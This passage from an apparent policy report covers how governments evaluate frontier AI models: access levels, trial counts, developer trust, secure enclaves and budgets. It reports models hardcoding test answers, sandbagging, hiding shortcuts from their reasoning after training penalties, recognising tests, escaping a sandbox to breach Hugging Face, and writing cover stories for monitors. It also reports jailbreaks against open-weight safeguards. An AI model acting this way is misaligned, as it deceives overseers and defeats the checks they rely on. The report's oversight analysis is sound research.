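In *AuditBench*, more access did not always help. White-box tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9% on the easiest group of models, but lowered it by three to four percentage points on the models trained hardest not to confess. The worst tool, which altered the model's activations to make it more honest, cut the investigating agent's overall success rate from 35.5% to 22.3%. It led models to confess to faults they did not have, which the agent then investigated.

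At other times the agent had the evidence but could not use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing the expected test answers into its code. A sparse autoencoder gave the agent a good clue, a concept related to the input and output formats of programming contests, but the agent kept asking general questions about code. A human specialist might have done better. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model, and Sheshadri and colleagues expect the gap between having a tool and using it well to narrow as agents improve.

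The human testers in the sandbagging game had similar trouble. Their deception detectors, which read activations, correctly flagged one of the sandbagging models. But they also flagged harmless models that used too many double negatives, a habit the opposing team had planted to cause false alarms. The testers did not trust the detectors enough to rely on them, although Taylor and colleagues judged afterward that doing so would have made their predictions somewhat better.

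Tools for reading a model's internals are improving, so the ranking may not last. In *Activation Oracles* (2025), a language model trained to answer questions about another model's activations matched or beat the best black-box methods on two of three tests of whether a model was keeping a secret. On one of the tests, it answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best earlier interpretability tool. An access agreement that covers only the kinds of access that are useful today could be out of date within a year.

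More information about how people use a model does not necessarily change the findings either. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, gave an automated auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and code. The average score for how well its tests passed for real use rose from 4.6% to 32.8%, but the rate at which models cheated on their tasks did not change significantly. This result was still useful because, without it, someone could have dismissed the earlier cheating rate as a product of artificial tests.

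Deeper access gives an evaluator more options, but its staff still have to choose among them and interpret the results. An institute with few interpretability specialists might learn more from extra queries than from a set of activations.

### How many queries are enough?

Some dangerous behavior is rare, and then the number of queries decides whether an evaluator sees it at all. Suppose a model fails once in every 1,000 trials on average, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through one trial without a failure is 0.999, and the chance of getting through *n* of them is 0.999 multiplied by itself *n* times. For a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure, the evaluator needs this number to fall to 0.05:

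0.999ⁿ ≤ 0.05, so n ≥ ln(0.05) / ln(0.999) ≈ 2,994.2

To have a 95% chance of seeing a failure that occurs in 1 of every 1,000 conversations on average, an evaluator needs 2,995 trials. With 1,000 trials the chance is about 63%, and with 100 it is less than 10%. Once the model is on sale, a service that handles a million conversations a day would produce the same failure about 1,000 times daily.

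The number of trials needed is roughly three divided by the failure rate, so detecting a one-in-a-million failure takes about three million. Even these figures are optimistic, because 3,000 rewordings of the same question are not 3,000 independent trials, and a failure that occurs only after a particular phrase may never turn up in a test that leaves the phrase out.

With grey-box access, an evaluator can sometimes estimate how likely a failure is from a single query. If the failure is a short, known answer, the word probabilities can show that the model has, for example, a 0.1% chance of giving it. Charnock and colleagues make the more general point that probabilities vary less than sampled answers, so an evaluator needs fewer samples for a statistically sound result. The single-query method is of little use for a hacking attempt that runs to thousands of steps, because there is no one answer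 whose probability the evaluator can look up.

Long tasks also make each trial more expensive. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), most of them at UK AISI, tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and measured the effect of letting them use far more tokens than usual. Tokens are the words and word fragments that a model reads and writes. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, they raised the limit from a typical 64,000 tokens per attempt to 5 million and let the models submit answers repeatedly.

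Larger budgets substantially improved scores in several fields, including cybersecurity and advanced mathematics. Newer models generally scored higher at the large budgets, so a small fixed budget may most understate what the newest models can do, and these are the models governments most want to test before release. Some of the gain came from telling models whether an answer was right, which a real user could not always do. This feedback seems realistic for hacking, because an attacker usually finds out whether the break-in worked.

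The shorter hacking challenges had a limit of 50 million tokens per attempt, so 2,995 attempts could use about 150 billion tokens. McFadyen and colleagues made five attempts at each task. That already takes a lot of computing, but the results can still depend heavily on luck, because a model that succeeds one time in ten has a 59% chance of failing all five.

### What the access levels contain, and how much time they allow

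Charnock and colleagues propose three levels of access to try to turn such considerations into something a company and an evaluator could agree on. Each level includes everything in the one before it.

| | Level 1 | Level 2 adds | Level 3 adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model | Queries before release; the model's written reasoning; versions from different points in training; versions without refusals; filters that the evaluator can turn off | Training on the evaluator's own data; word probabilities; control over how the model picks its words; the filters' responses | All activations; training toward a goal that the evaluator sets; direct access to the filters |
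| Information | System prompt; the model's tools; topics in and missing from the training data; performance of safeguards; basic statements about internal tests | Detailed methods of internal tests; settings used in the product | Full internal test reports and transcripts; detailed contents of the training data |
| Time | At least 20 business days | At least 20 business days | More than 20 business days |

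Level 1 already gives evaluators far more access than a paying customer gets. Charnock and colleagues think companies could offer Level 2 now, and the sandbagging game suggests that its most valuable addition may be permission to train the model. But researchers classify this permission differently. Brundage and colleagues count custom training, and even model versions without refusals, as outside-the-box access. A report that describes an evaluation only as "black-box" can therefore leave readers unsure whether the testers had the most important kinds of access.

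Real arrangements combine different levels of access. OpenAI and Anthropic have given UK AISI and CAISI several versions of their safety filters, with details of how the filters are built and where they are known to be weak, which is at least Level 2 access to the safeguards. But outside testers had only about a week with Claude Sonnet 4, which falls short of Level 1.

The 20 business days come from the EU Code of Practice, which treats them as enough for most evaluations. Nobody seems to have run an experiment that gives similar teams either one week or four to test the same model. Charnock and colleagues argue mainly from examples and from what the work involves. They say that in three weeks or less, evaluators can run existing tests and find the obvious weaknesses, but usually cannot design new tests, build the software that lets a model work as an agent, or repeat failed runs.

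The sandbagging game comes closest to direct evidence. The testers had 160 person-hours for the first phase and 80 for the second, when they could train the models. They ran out of time in the second phase, so they left one model untrained and did not get to the hacking task on which one of the sandbagging models was underperforming. Later analysis showed that these checks would probably have corrected two of their wrong answers. Permission to train the models helped them less because they had so little time to use it.

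Outside investigators can face even tighter limits after something goes wrong. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Goyal and colleagues note that the only external investigators were three researchers who worked at OpenAI's offices for six days and could not query the main model involved.

Charnock and colleagues think a developer could partly make up for a short test by offering word probabilities or fuller documentation, but that different kinds of access are not true substitutes. Goyal and colleagues are more hopeful about exchanging one resource for another. Their results support doing so when the model's outputs already contain the answer, as in the fairness task. In the manipulation task, an evaluator who accepted more queries in place of access to the model's internals would have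 gained nothing, however many queries the developer allowed.

Longer tests have a drawback because companies often keep changing a model until shortly before release. An evaluator who takes the full 20 days may produce a thorough report on a version that the company never releases.

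## What must an evaluator take on the developer's word?

An evaluator outside the company usually cannot tell whether the version it tested is the one customers get. It also cannot see what was in the training data, how the company trained the model, what the model has done inside the company, or whether a stronger one exists. Missing any one of these facts can lead an evaluator to draw a wrong conclusion from a correct test result. Brundage and colleagues rank audits on four levels, according to how much the auditor takes on trust. The best practice they found in January 2026 reached only the lowest level. At the highest level, an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company, but Brundage and colleagues think the top two levels are not yet feasible.

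### Is the tested model the one on sale?

Suppose an evaluator finds in March that a model refuses 99% of requests for help with nerve agents. In April the company retrains the model because customers complain that it refuses harmless chemistry questions. The new version may also refuse fewer requests about nerve agents, but it keeps the same name, so the March report still seems to describe it.

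The company can change how the model performs without changing its weights. It can loosen a filter, connect the model to a search engine or let it reason for longer before it answers. A model that failed a hacking test under the old settings might pass under the new ones.

Companies also have a motive to swap versions on purpose. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne point out in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation* (2025) that the changes that make a model do well in a safety test can make it less useful to customers. They compare the problem to the Volkswagen emissions scandal. Volkswagen's software detected official tests from the position of the steering wheel, the car's speed, the engine's running time and the air pressure, and weakened the emission controls the rest of the time. An AI company would not need such software, because it usually knows when the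 tests are taking place and runs the model on its own computers.

Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate finding can become misleading within days or weeks, even if no one cheats. They want each report to state the conditions under which its findings hold and to expire automatically when those conditions change.

Bucknall and colleagues suggest an easy first step: giving every version of a model an arbitrary identification number. Competitors would learn nothing about the model's design from the number, and two evaluators could at least establish whether they had tested the same version. They would still have to trust the company to assign the numbers correctly.

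### Were the questions in the training data?

In 2023 researchers showed that GPT-4 could draw a unicorn in TikZ, a language for producing diagrams. GPT-4 may have reasoned its way to the drawing, which would be impressive, or it may have adapted a similar one from its training data, since an online forum has a collection of animals drawn in TikZ. Bucknall and colleagues use the example to show that a tester needs to see the training data to tell which it did.

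Training on test questions can make a model look more dangerous or safer than it is, depending on the test. If a model has memorized the answers to a hacking exam, evaluators may overestimate the danger and cause an unnecessary delay. Training on the questions in a safeguards test hides weaknesses, which could lead a government to accept a release it should have opposed. Rewording the questions can expose memorized answers, but it helps less if the company trained the model on thousands of other questions in the same style.

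### How was the model trained?

Models that learn by trial and error often earn points through shortcuts, such as writing a test's expected answers into their code, which is called reward hacking. Evaluators look for this partly by reading the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, where the shortcut often appears. How far an evaluator can rely on that reasoning depends on what the company rewarded during training.

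Google supplied a clear example in October 2026. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which the company accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. According to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent over the run, while features of the solutions that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of shortcuts the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

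An evaluator who read only the reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the training had removed most of the problem. Suppose the model took 100 shortcuts at the start, and that the 26% rise in suspicious features means it took 126 at the end. It would have admitted to about 89 at the start and about 80 at the end. Admitted shortcuts would have fallen by a tenth, while unadmitted ones would have risen from 11 to 46. The true numbers may differ, since suspicious features are only an indirect sign of a shortcut, but the reasoning and the behavior clearly moved in opposite directions.

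Access to an early version of the model as well as the final one would have misled the evaluator further, because the comparison would have made the apparent improvement look more convincing. An evaluator who knew about the penalty would have discounted the reasoning and inspected the solutions, which takes more work but requires only black-box access. In this case, a sentence about the training history would have helped the evaluator more than a good deal of extra access to the model.

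Google studied a small run that did not contribute to any product, so the size of the effect in a full-scale model is uncertain. It is fairly clear that the penalty on the reasoning caused the effect, because in a comparable run without it, the model kept mentioning its shortcuts at about the same rate.

Similar accidents have affected commercial models. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* discusses an error that exposed the chain of thought to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, the model that UK AISI tested in April. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, and Anthropic did not notice it for a long time. An evaluator who asked Anthropic during that time whether it had trained on the chain of thought could have received a sincere but wrong answer. Outsiders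 know about the error because Anthropic eventually reported it.

Redwood Research, a group that studies the risks of advanced AI, thinks inspecting 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have been enough to find the error. If 8% of episodes are affected, a random sample of 100 has only about a 0.02% chance (0.92¹⁰⁰) of containing none of them. An evaluator with access to such samples could do this check in an afternoon if it knew what to look for. But an earlier, separate error in Opus 4.6 affected fewer than one episode in 10,000, so a sample of 100 would have had at most a 1% chance of catching it.

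Redwood does not attribute most of the reticence it sees in Claude's reasoning to these errors. It also notes that Anthropic's risk report relies little on the chain of thought. The errors matter most to evaluators who do rely on the chain of thought.

### Does the model recognize a test?

*Evaluation awareness* is a model's ability to tell a test from real use. Such a model may behave well because it detects that it is being tested, behave badly because it detects that nothing in the simulation is real, or deliberately do poorly on a test of dangerous skills. In each case, even an accurate record of how the model behaves in tests is a poor guide to how it behaves elsewhere.

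Tests in 2025 already showed that models had a substantial ability to recognize when they were being evaluated. Needham and colleagues gave nine frontier models 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources and asked which were tests. The models reached AUROC scores of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts, compared with 0.5 for guessing. The same year, Apollo Research found that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being in an evaluation in up to a third of some tests for scheming. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 said it suspected it was being tested 20% of the time early in its training and 80% of the time later.

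Researchers from UK AISI and the training program LASR Labs made a more careful measurement in September 2026 (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, *EvalDetectBench*). They collected 413 transcripts of tests and 333 of real use, then showed each one to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the person seemed to need the answer or to be grading it. They chose the questions separately for each model because wording that worked well on one could fail on another.

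The 12 models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three closed families, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. Anthropic's scores ranged from 0.76 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.89 for Claude Opus 4.6. The models in the study are now several releases old. If the trend has continued, the models governments are testing today are better at this.

These scores measure how well models can recognize a test when asked directly, not how often they wonder unprompted whether they are being tested, or whether they then change their behavior. Li and colleagues treat the scores as an upper limit on spontaneous awareness, assuming the models answered honestly, which nobody has tested. In the coding audits by Kissane and colleagues, more realistic tests did not significantly change how often models cheated, which is some evidence that awareness affects behavior less than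 one might fear.

Still, *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to assess whether one frontier model was misaligned, meaning disposed to act against its developer's intentions. The evaluator considered its own results unreliable because the model had so often remarked that it was being tested.

That evaluator could at least see the problem, but a model can also recognize a test without writing anything about it. Models that do not reason in writing mention evaluations less than 1% of the time. The absence of such remarks is even harder to interpret if the company has trained on the chain of thought, because the model may have learned to leave them out.

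Evidence from a model's activations can help evaluators detect whether the model recognizes a test. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* reports that simple probes trained on the activations of six models could separate test prompts from real ones, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer of each model. Other researchers altered the activations associated with awareness of being tested, which changed the models' safety-related behavior. An evaluator with white-box access could therefore suppress that awareness and check whether the model still behaves well. Li and colleagues favor adding such methods to their own but note that outsiders cannot use them on closed frontier models.

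Even the black-box measurement works better with the developer's data. Every judge model, whichever company made it, rated transcripts from Claude models as more like real use. The identity of the model that wrote a transcript accounted for 11.25% of the variation in scores, when ideally it would account for none. The best remedy is to compare tests with real conversations from the same family of models. The developer has millions of these, while Li and colleagues had to assemble theirs from public collections and then apply a statistical correction.

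### Internal use and unreleased models

A company's own staff and software agents may use a model far more than any evaluator does, both before and after release. The company's logs can contain rare failures that a test of a few thousand trials would probably miss. An evaluator might see no attempt to escape the test environment in 500 runs and report that the model stays within its limits, when the company has already recorded an escape. A model can also do harm without ever reaching a customer, which is another reason Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover internal use. OpenAI's agents did such harm when they broke into Hugging Face in the summer of 2026.

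An undisclosed model is the hardest for an outsider to test. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) cites more than two dozen sources familiar with debates inside the two companies. They told Axios that both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these models have been difficult or impossible to contain or control in internal tests. Many employees no longer believe the models can be released safely. Some think the problem is fixable, while others want the companies to stop training new models.

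The sources also said that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning entirely or write a misleading "cover story" for the people monitoring them. If so, these models also have the weakness that Google observed in a small experiment, though outsiders cannot tell whether the cause is the same.

The sources are anonymous, and people who want development to slow down may have been more willing than others to talk. But there is public evidence for the gap in ability. An unreleased version of Claude was behind the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years, and an unreleased OpenAI model helped to prove hundreds of other results. In their replies to Mills, the companies did not deny that such models exist. OpenAI's spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's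 said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company's responsibility extends to how it uses models itself.

A government that tests only public models could assess each one correctly and still misjudge the state of the technology. It might find that the best public model cannot break into a well-defended network and conclude that it has a year to prepare, while a company is already running an unreleased model that can. The American testing scheme covers models in development, but only when the developer chooses to offer them.

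### The developer can see the questions

Information also leaks from the evaluator to the developer. When a company hosts the test on its own computers, every question passes through its systems. The company could keep the questions and train its next model on them, either deliberately or by accidentally including the logs in its training data. Some companies offer customers a "zero data retention" option, but Bucknall and colleagues could not establish whether it applies to outside evaluations, or how an evaluator would verify it.

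Test designers already take precautions against exposing their questions to developers. When OpenAI's o3 model took the ARC-AGI reasoning test, the organizers used only a "semi-private" set of questions and kept their fully private set away from the company's servers. Government evaluators have more at stake, because a good set of questions about weapons or hacking can reveal what the government knows and worries about, and may itself be dangerous.

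However, developers have a legitimate interest in watching evaluators work. An evaluator with special permissions could go beyond the agreed tests or handle the model carelessly, and the company may want to know as it happens. The company does not need the test questions for this, but it is hard to supervise an evaluator without seeing them.

Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem and define it with sets. Let *P* stand for the information a party wants to keep private and *R* for the information it requires from the other side, with *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator. The problem exists when

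P_M ∩ R_E ≠ ∅ and P_E ∩ R_M ≠ ∅.

The evaluator and the developer each need information that the other wants to keep private. The evaluator may need the training data, for example, and the developer may need a record of the evaluator's activities. This information includes assurances, such as that the tested version is the one on sale.

They argue that outside evaluation cannot be reliable until both evaluators and companies are protected, and that current practice mostly protects the companies, which can refuse terms they dislike. They also argue that a badly written law could reverse the imbalance and force companies to weaken the security of their models.

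One objection to Bucknall and colleagues' argument is that secrecy makes evaluators less effective. After an early outside audit of one of its models, Anthropic said it could have helped the auditors find more if it had known their methods. Bucknall and colleagues accept that developers often know best how to test their own models. But they would rather have companies share more information with evaluators than have evaluators reveal their tests, even if the evaluators then spend time rediscovering what the company already knew. That seems right for test questions an evaluator wants to reuse. Secrecy helps little in a one-off investigation of a strange result, where an hour with the company's engineers may help more.

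### Why do developers withhold data?

Theft of the weights is the most serious worry, since frontier models already cost tens of millions of dollars to train in 2024. Each additional person or building with access gives a thief another opportunity. Activations are also sensitive, to the extent that someone could use them to reconstruct the model.

Trade secrets are often easier to carry away than model weights. Bucknall and colleagues cite an estimate that better designs and training methods have roughly halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance every eight months. A competitor that learned a few such methods could save a great deal of money.

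Training data and logs may contain other people's private information. Google can draw on data from YouTube, and Meta on data from Facebook and Instagram. European privacy law may prevent both companies from passing users' data to an evaluator, even a public one. Companies also have a less respectable motive for keeping training data secret, since secrecy makes it harder for authors to prove that a developer copied their books.

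These reasons justify refusing to copy the weights or hand over raw conversations, but they hardly apply to a version number, a statement that the reward system could see the model's reasoning, or a confidential notice that a stronger model exists. A company could answer many of an evaluator's most important questions in one sentence, though the evaluator would have to take the answer on trust.

### What can secure hardware and fingerprints prove?

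Technical methods could replace some of that trust. One is a secure enclave, a protected part of a chip that even the computer's owner cannot look into. A test in an enclave would work roughly like this:

1. The developer and the evaluator agree on a program that puts questions to the model and scores the answers, and both inspect it.
2. The program starts inside the enclave, and the chip produces a signed statement of exactly which program is running.
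3. Both sides check the statement. The developer then sends in the weights and the evaluator sends in the questions, both encrypted so that only the enclave can read them.
4. The program runs the test and releases only what the two sides agreed on, such as the total score.

Bucknall and colleagues describe a working demonstration from 2024 in which the evaluator tested a model without seeing its weights or showing the developer the questions. However, it could run only benchmarks, and the evaluator had to learn the model's architecture. An open-ended investigation is harder to arrange, because if the evaluator can send any input and read the answers in private, the developer can no longer check that the evaluator is following the rules.

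A cryptographic fingerprint can reveal whether one version of a model has been swapped for another. A standard formula turns the file of weights into a short string of characters. The same file always produces the same string, a change to a single weight produces a different one, and nobody can work out the weights from the string. The developer would give the evaluator the fingerprint before the test, and the enclave would calculate it again from the weights it received. After release, secure hardware in the company's data centers would repeat the calculation on the model that customers use. If all the strings match, the tested and released weights are the same.

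The last calculation is the difficult one. If the company reports the string itself, the evaluator must still take its word, so trustworthy hardware has to compute the string wherever the model runs. Bucknall and colleagues regard guarantees of this kind as a longer-term possibility. A fingerprint of the weights also leaves out the filters, tools, instructions and thinking time, unless the two sides include these in the calculation. The fingerprint is oversensitive too, since a harmless compression of the model to save money changes the string as completely as a dangerous retraining would.

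Other cryptographic proposals would let a company prove the result of an audit without revealing the model. Bucknall and colleagues found that all the ones they reviewed assumed the company could see the audit, and in 2025 they knew of no work on proving that a company was not logging an evaluator's questions. They also suggest a neutral intermediary that sees everything and tells each side only what it needs. This requires no new technology, but companies would have to give up some control, and the two sides would have to find an intermediary they both trusted.

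An enclave can protect questions during a test, but it cannot show that the company had never seen similar ones. A matching fingerprint does not show how the company produced the weights, or whether it has better ones on another computer. If an evaluator had used both methods on the model from Google's experiment, it would have tested the genuine model and obtained an accurate score, but seen no sign of the penalty. Someone would have had to examine the training records and understand what the reward system was doing to find it.

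## How much expertise do governments have of their own?

Experience training a large model helps an evaluator spot a misplaced penalty in a company's training records, and most people with that experience work for AI companies. Governments can hire some of them, borrow others, or look for people who learned similar skills elsewhere. How much of this they can do depends partly on their budgets, which differ greatly among the main government evaluators.

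### Money and staff

CAISI has about $15 million for 2026, according to Transformer. Congress appropriated $10 million, and the rest is half of a $10 million loan, spread over two years, from a federal fund for modernizing government technology. Training one frontier model already cost tens of millions of dollars in 2024, more than the center's entire 2026 budget.

UK AISI has almost six times as much money, a little under $90 million, and more than three times as many staff. It can therefore spend more per employee on both salaries and computing.

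A headcount is a poor measure of how much testing an institution can do. *Who Should Develop Which AI Evaluations?*, by Thurnherr, Trager and colleagues, describes the work an evaluation requires. Evaluators have to work out how a model could contribute to a disaster and turn that into a question that can be tested. Then they have to write the tasks, build the software that lets the model attempt them, find the prompts that bring out its best performance, and decide how to score the results. A virologist may be able to write the tasks but not the software. An institute with a hundred technical staff might still have only two or three people who could lead the work on a particular risk.

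CAISI has a few such people. Transformer reports that the center's technical staff have a reputation as some of the best in the federal government. One of them is Paul Christiano, the head of AI safety, who used to lead work on model alignment at OpenAI. But the center's work is less visible than UK AISI's. When OpenAI released GPT-5.6 and Anthropic released Mythos and Fable, the companies' safety reports listed multiple vulnerabilities that UK AISI had found and none that CAISI had found. This is only rough evidence, because companies choose what to put in these reports and CAISI may have done useful work in confidence.

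CAISI's funding may increase. The proposed AI Security and Innovation Act would raise it to $20 million, the most that House rules allowed. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI expects this would let the center do slightly more of what it already does. The draft Great American AI Act would authorize $100 million, but it had little chance of passing as a whole in this Congress. If neither passes and nothing replaces the loan, CAISI's funding could return to about $10 million a year.

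### What developers supply, and how it could bias results

Hiring is the most visible way governments gain developers' expertise. UK AISI recruited from Google DeepMind and other leading companies, and CEPA says these hires helped build trust between the institute and developers. Former employees know which shortcuts engineers take and which internal tests a company is likely to have run. They may also have friends at the company, own its shares, or hope to return. Herbie Bradley, who helped set up the institute, is now founding an AI startup in San Francisco.

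There is little evidence that such ties have softened UK AISI's findings. It has found serious flaws in every leading model, which one would not expect from a captured institution. But CEPA's account is friendly and was written by a Google Public Policy Fellow, and a list of published flaws cannot rule out a subtler bias. People trained at the same few companies may share assumptions about which risks are worth testing. Recruiting elsewhere should help, and in September 2025 the institute appointed a former chief AI officer of GCHQ, Britain's signals-intelligence agency, as its interim director. Suspicion can do damage even without evidence of bias. The White House's dislike of Anthropic contributed to CAISI losing a director after four days.

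Secondments, in which a company temporarily lends an employee to the government, bring more current knowledge than permanent hires do. They also create a greater conflict of interest, because the company still decides on the employee's next promotion and gets back someone who knows how the government tests its products. These risks exist whether or not any seconded employee has abused the arrangement.

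Tests that developers and governments write together can combine knowledge that neither has alone, as with the nuclear classifier that Anthropic built from a government list of warning signs. But the company also learns what the questions look like, so it could train its model on similar ones or, more innocently, steer the work toward risks the model already handles well. The sandbagging game showed that developers could train a model to hide its abilities, but not that any company has done so in a government's test.

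A developer can also help evaluators get the best performance out of its model, for example by recommending prompts, tools and settings. Without this help, evaluators may underestimate what the model can do. But relying on it means depending on the company's effort, and a company hoping for a reassuring result on a weapons test has little reason to try hard. Uneven help can also distort comparisons. If evaluators get advice on American models but not Chinese models, the Chinese models will look somewhat weaker than they are.

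Free computing credits matter because good tests now use a lot of computing. One simulated network attack that UK AISI and CAISI use allows a model 100 million tokens per attempt, so ten attempts can use a billion. A developer that provides free credits makes the test affordable, but it also gains influence over how many attempts the evaluators can run. Buying their own computers would remove that influence only for models whose weights governments have, because closed models run on the developer's machines.

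### What can public staff do without permission?

Once a company has published a model's weights, a government can test the model for as long as it likes, retrain it and examine its activations without the company's permission. If government evaluations of these open-weight models were still shallow, lack of access could not be the cause.

CAISI has tested a series of Chinese open-weight models since 2025. It judged Kimi K2 Thinking the most capable Chinese model at its release in November 2025, and in April 2026 it put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier. It next evaluated GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released on June 16. The 21-page report, *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), is dated July 8, 22 days after the release. CAISI found the model similar overall to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and similar at hacking to Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from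 February 2026. It also examined the model's safeguards, with mixed results.

That is quick work for a small center. But CAISI tested the safeguards only against jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's refusals, although it could also have retrained the model to remove the safeguards. Lack of time or staff may explain the choice. Or the testers may have seen little point in spending a week to confirm what NIST (2026) states in its summary, that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own computers can get around its safeguards, however robust they are.

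UK AISI also tested GLM-5.2, which provides a check on CAISI's results. It too found the model similar to Opus 4.6 on short hacking tasks, but closer to Opus 4.5, from November 2025, on longer simulated attacks. It concluded that the model trailed the frontier by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open-weight models released between January and September 2025. The smaller gap is bad for defenders, but it makes open-weight models more useful for governments to study. Even without a developer's permission, evaluators would now be studying abilities that the best closed models had roughly half a year earlier.

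*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model in its most recent open-weight evaluation, published on September 17. Z.ai had released the model on August 14. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, who work at Anthropic, also tested it. In their simulated tests, simple techniques got past its safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time, while the same attacks failed against Claude models with safeguards on. Anthropic has an interest in that contrast because it sells Claude, but a government that can repeat the tests can check the result itself.

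Other governments can evaluate a model themselves once its weights are public. Japan's AI Safety Institute published its own evaluation of GLM-5.3 on October 30 and found it more than twice as good as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to the Japanese news site 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). By contrast, Britain was the only country outside the United States that had the chance to evaluate Claude Mythos Preview.

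### The Kimi K3 tests

The joint British and American evaluation of Kimi K3 in July 2026 shows what government staff can do themselves and where they still need companies. The evaluators published results on July 23, a week after Moonshot released the model. Their main test was ExploitBench, a public benchmark from Carnegie Mellon University with 41 real vulnerabilities in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. For each vulnerability, the model tries to achieve increasingly serious results, from crashing the program to running code of the attacker's choice on the target.

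Kimi K3 scored 32%, compared with 24% for GLM-5.2. *China’s Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows* (Shen, 2026) reports that the leading American models averaged 76.2%. Kimi did not reach the highest level on any of the 41 tasks, while the American models reached it on an average of 20. This is fairly strong evidence that Kimi can't reach that level, but it does not prove it. If Kimi had a 7% chance of reaching it on each task, and the tasks were independent, it would still fail on all 41 about once in every 20 tests (0.93⁴¹ ≈ 0.05).

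The evaluators also used The Last Ones, a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11, and the most capable American models 28.5. Kimi completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven in ten for the strongest closed models. With so few attempts, Kimi's true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from below 1% to about 45%. NIST also cautions that the simulated network had no active defenders and contained a deliberate way in.

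CAISI normally combines results from many benchmarks on a single scale, using a method inspired by item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. The method estimates task difficulty and model ability together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. A gain of 400 points multiplies a model's odds of solving a task by ten, which would raise an even chance of success to about 91%. Kimi K3's position on the scale was unusually uncertain because it was based on ExploitBench alone.

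It did so because Moonshot had not yet published the weights, and the way Moonshot hosted the model let evaluators run only some of their tests. The comparison also relied on American companies' cooperation. To measure the full abilities of the closed American models, evaluators ran them with their safeguards disabled, which customers cannot do. Without that cooperation, they could have scored Kimi K3 but would have known less reliably how far it was behind the American models. Shen notes that the American models were unnamed, so outsiders cannot tell which companies' models Kimi K3 was compared with.

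### Bias from the government's side

The clearest sign of slant in CAISI's open-weight work comes from politicians. When the center evaluated several DeepSeek models in September 2025, NIST announced the results with a statement from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick that "American AI dominates" and that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". CAISI may find it awkward to report that a Chinese model has caught up when the secretary who oversees it has already declared American AI dominant.

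The figures look sound so far. CAISI and UK AISI agreed on how GLM-5.2 compares at short hacking tasks, although the two share research and may miss the same things. CAISI also called GLM-5.2 probably the most capable open-weight model at its release, a finding unfavorable to American open-weight developers. Bias could enter more easily through the choice of what to publish. CAISI released both GLM assessments without a British partner after the June halt on its reports, so the administration seems to have aimed the halt mainly at reports on American models.

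### Tests that governments run themselves

UK AISI's evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview shows how much a government can do itself with a closed model. Anthropic supplied the model, but the institute could publish its own conclusions within a week because it had already spent more than two years on its cyber tests. A government that began hiring only when the model was announced would not have had any tests ready to run.

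The institute also shares its methods through Inspect, its open-source software for running evaluations. Other evaluators can check and reuse its work, which especially helps countries that cannot afford a large team. But any test questions shared with the software can end up in training data.

NIST gets much of the subject knowledge for its AI Technology Evaluation platform from the organizations that supply the test data, so it does not have to get it from AI developers. A NIST division that specializes in testing technology launched the platform in July 2026. NIST invites outside organizations to contribute unpublished datasets, each with a task for a model to perform (NIST, 2026). Developers submit models, and NIST tests them in a closed environment and posts the scores with a measure of uncertainty. Because the data stay secret, a high score is unlikely to come from memorized answers.

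The platform does not yet test for dangerous capabilities. Its first three tests cover quantum dots (tiny semiconductor structures), genomics and events in videos, and it opened with results from a single model. NIST's *FAQs* warn against assuming that a model will do as well on new tasks. NIST hopes to expand to hundreds of tests and to handle sensitive unclassified data, but no developer has to submit anything. The platform removes one reason to distrust a score, but it does not give the government a way to test a model whose developer does not want it tested.

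NIST also writes guidance on how to evaluate models. In late 2026 the center asked for public comments, due by February 2027, on a draft about measuring uplift, meaning how much an AI system adds to what people can do without it. An earlier NIST publication covered the statistics of testing language models. Governments can do this kind of work without a frontier model, and it gives them a basis for questioning a company's methods as well as its results.

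### Should governments write the tests?

Someone still has to write the tests, and it need not be the government. Thurnherr and colleagues compare four arrangements:

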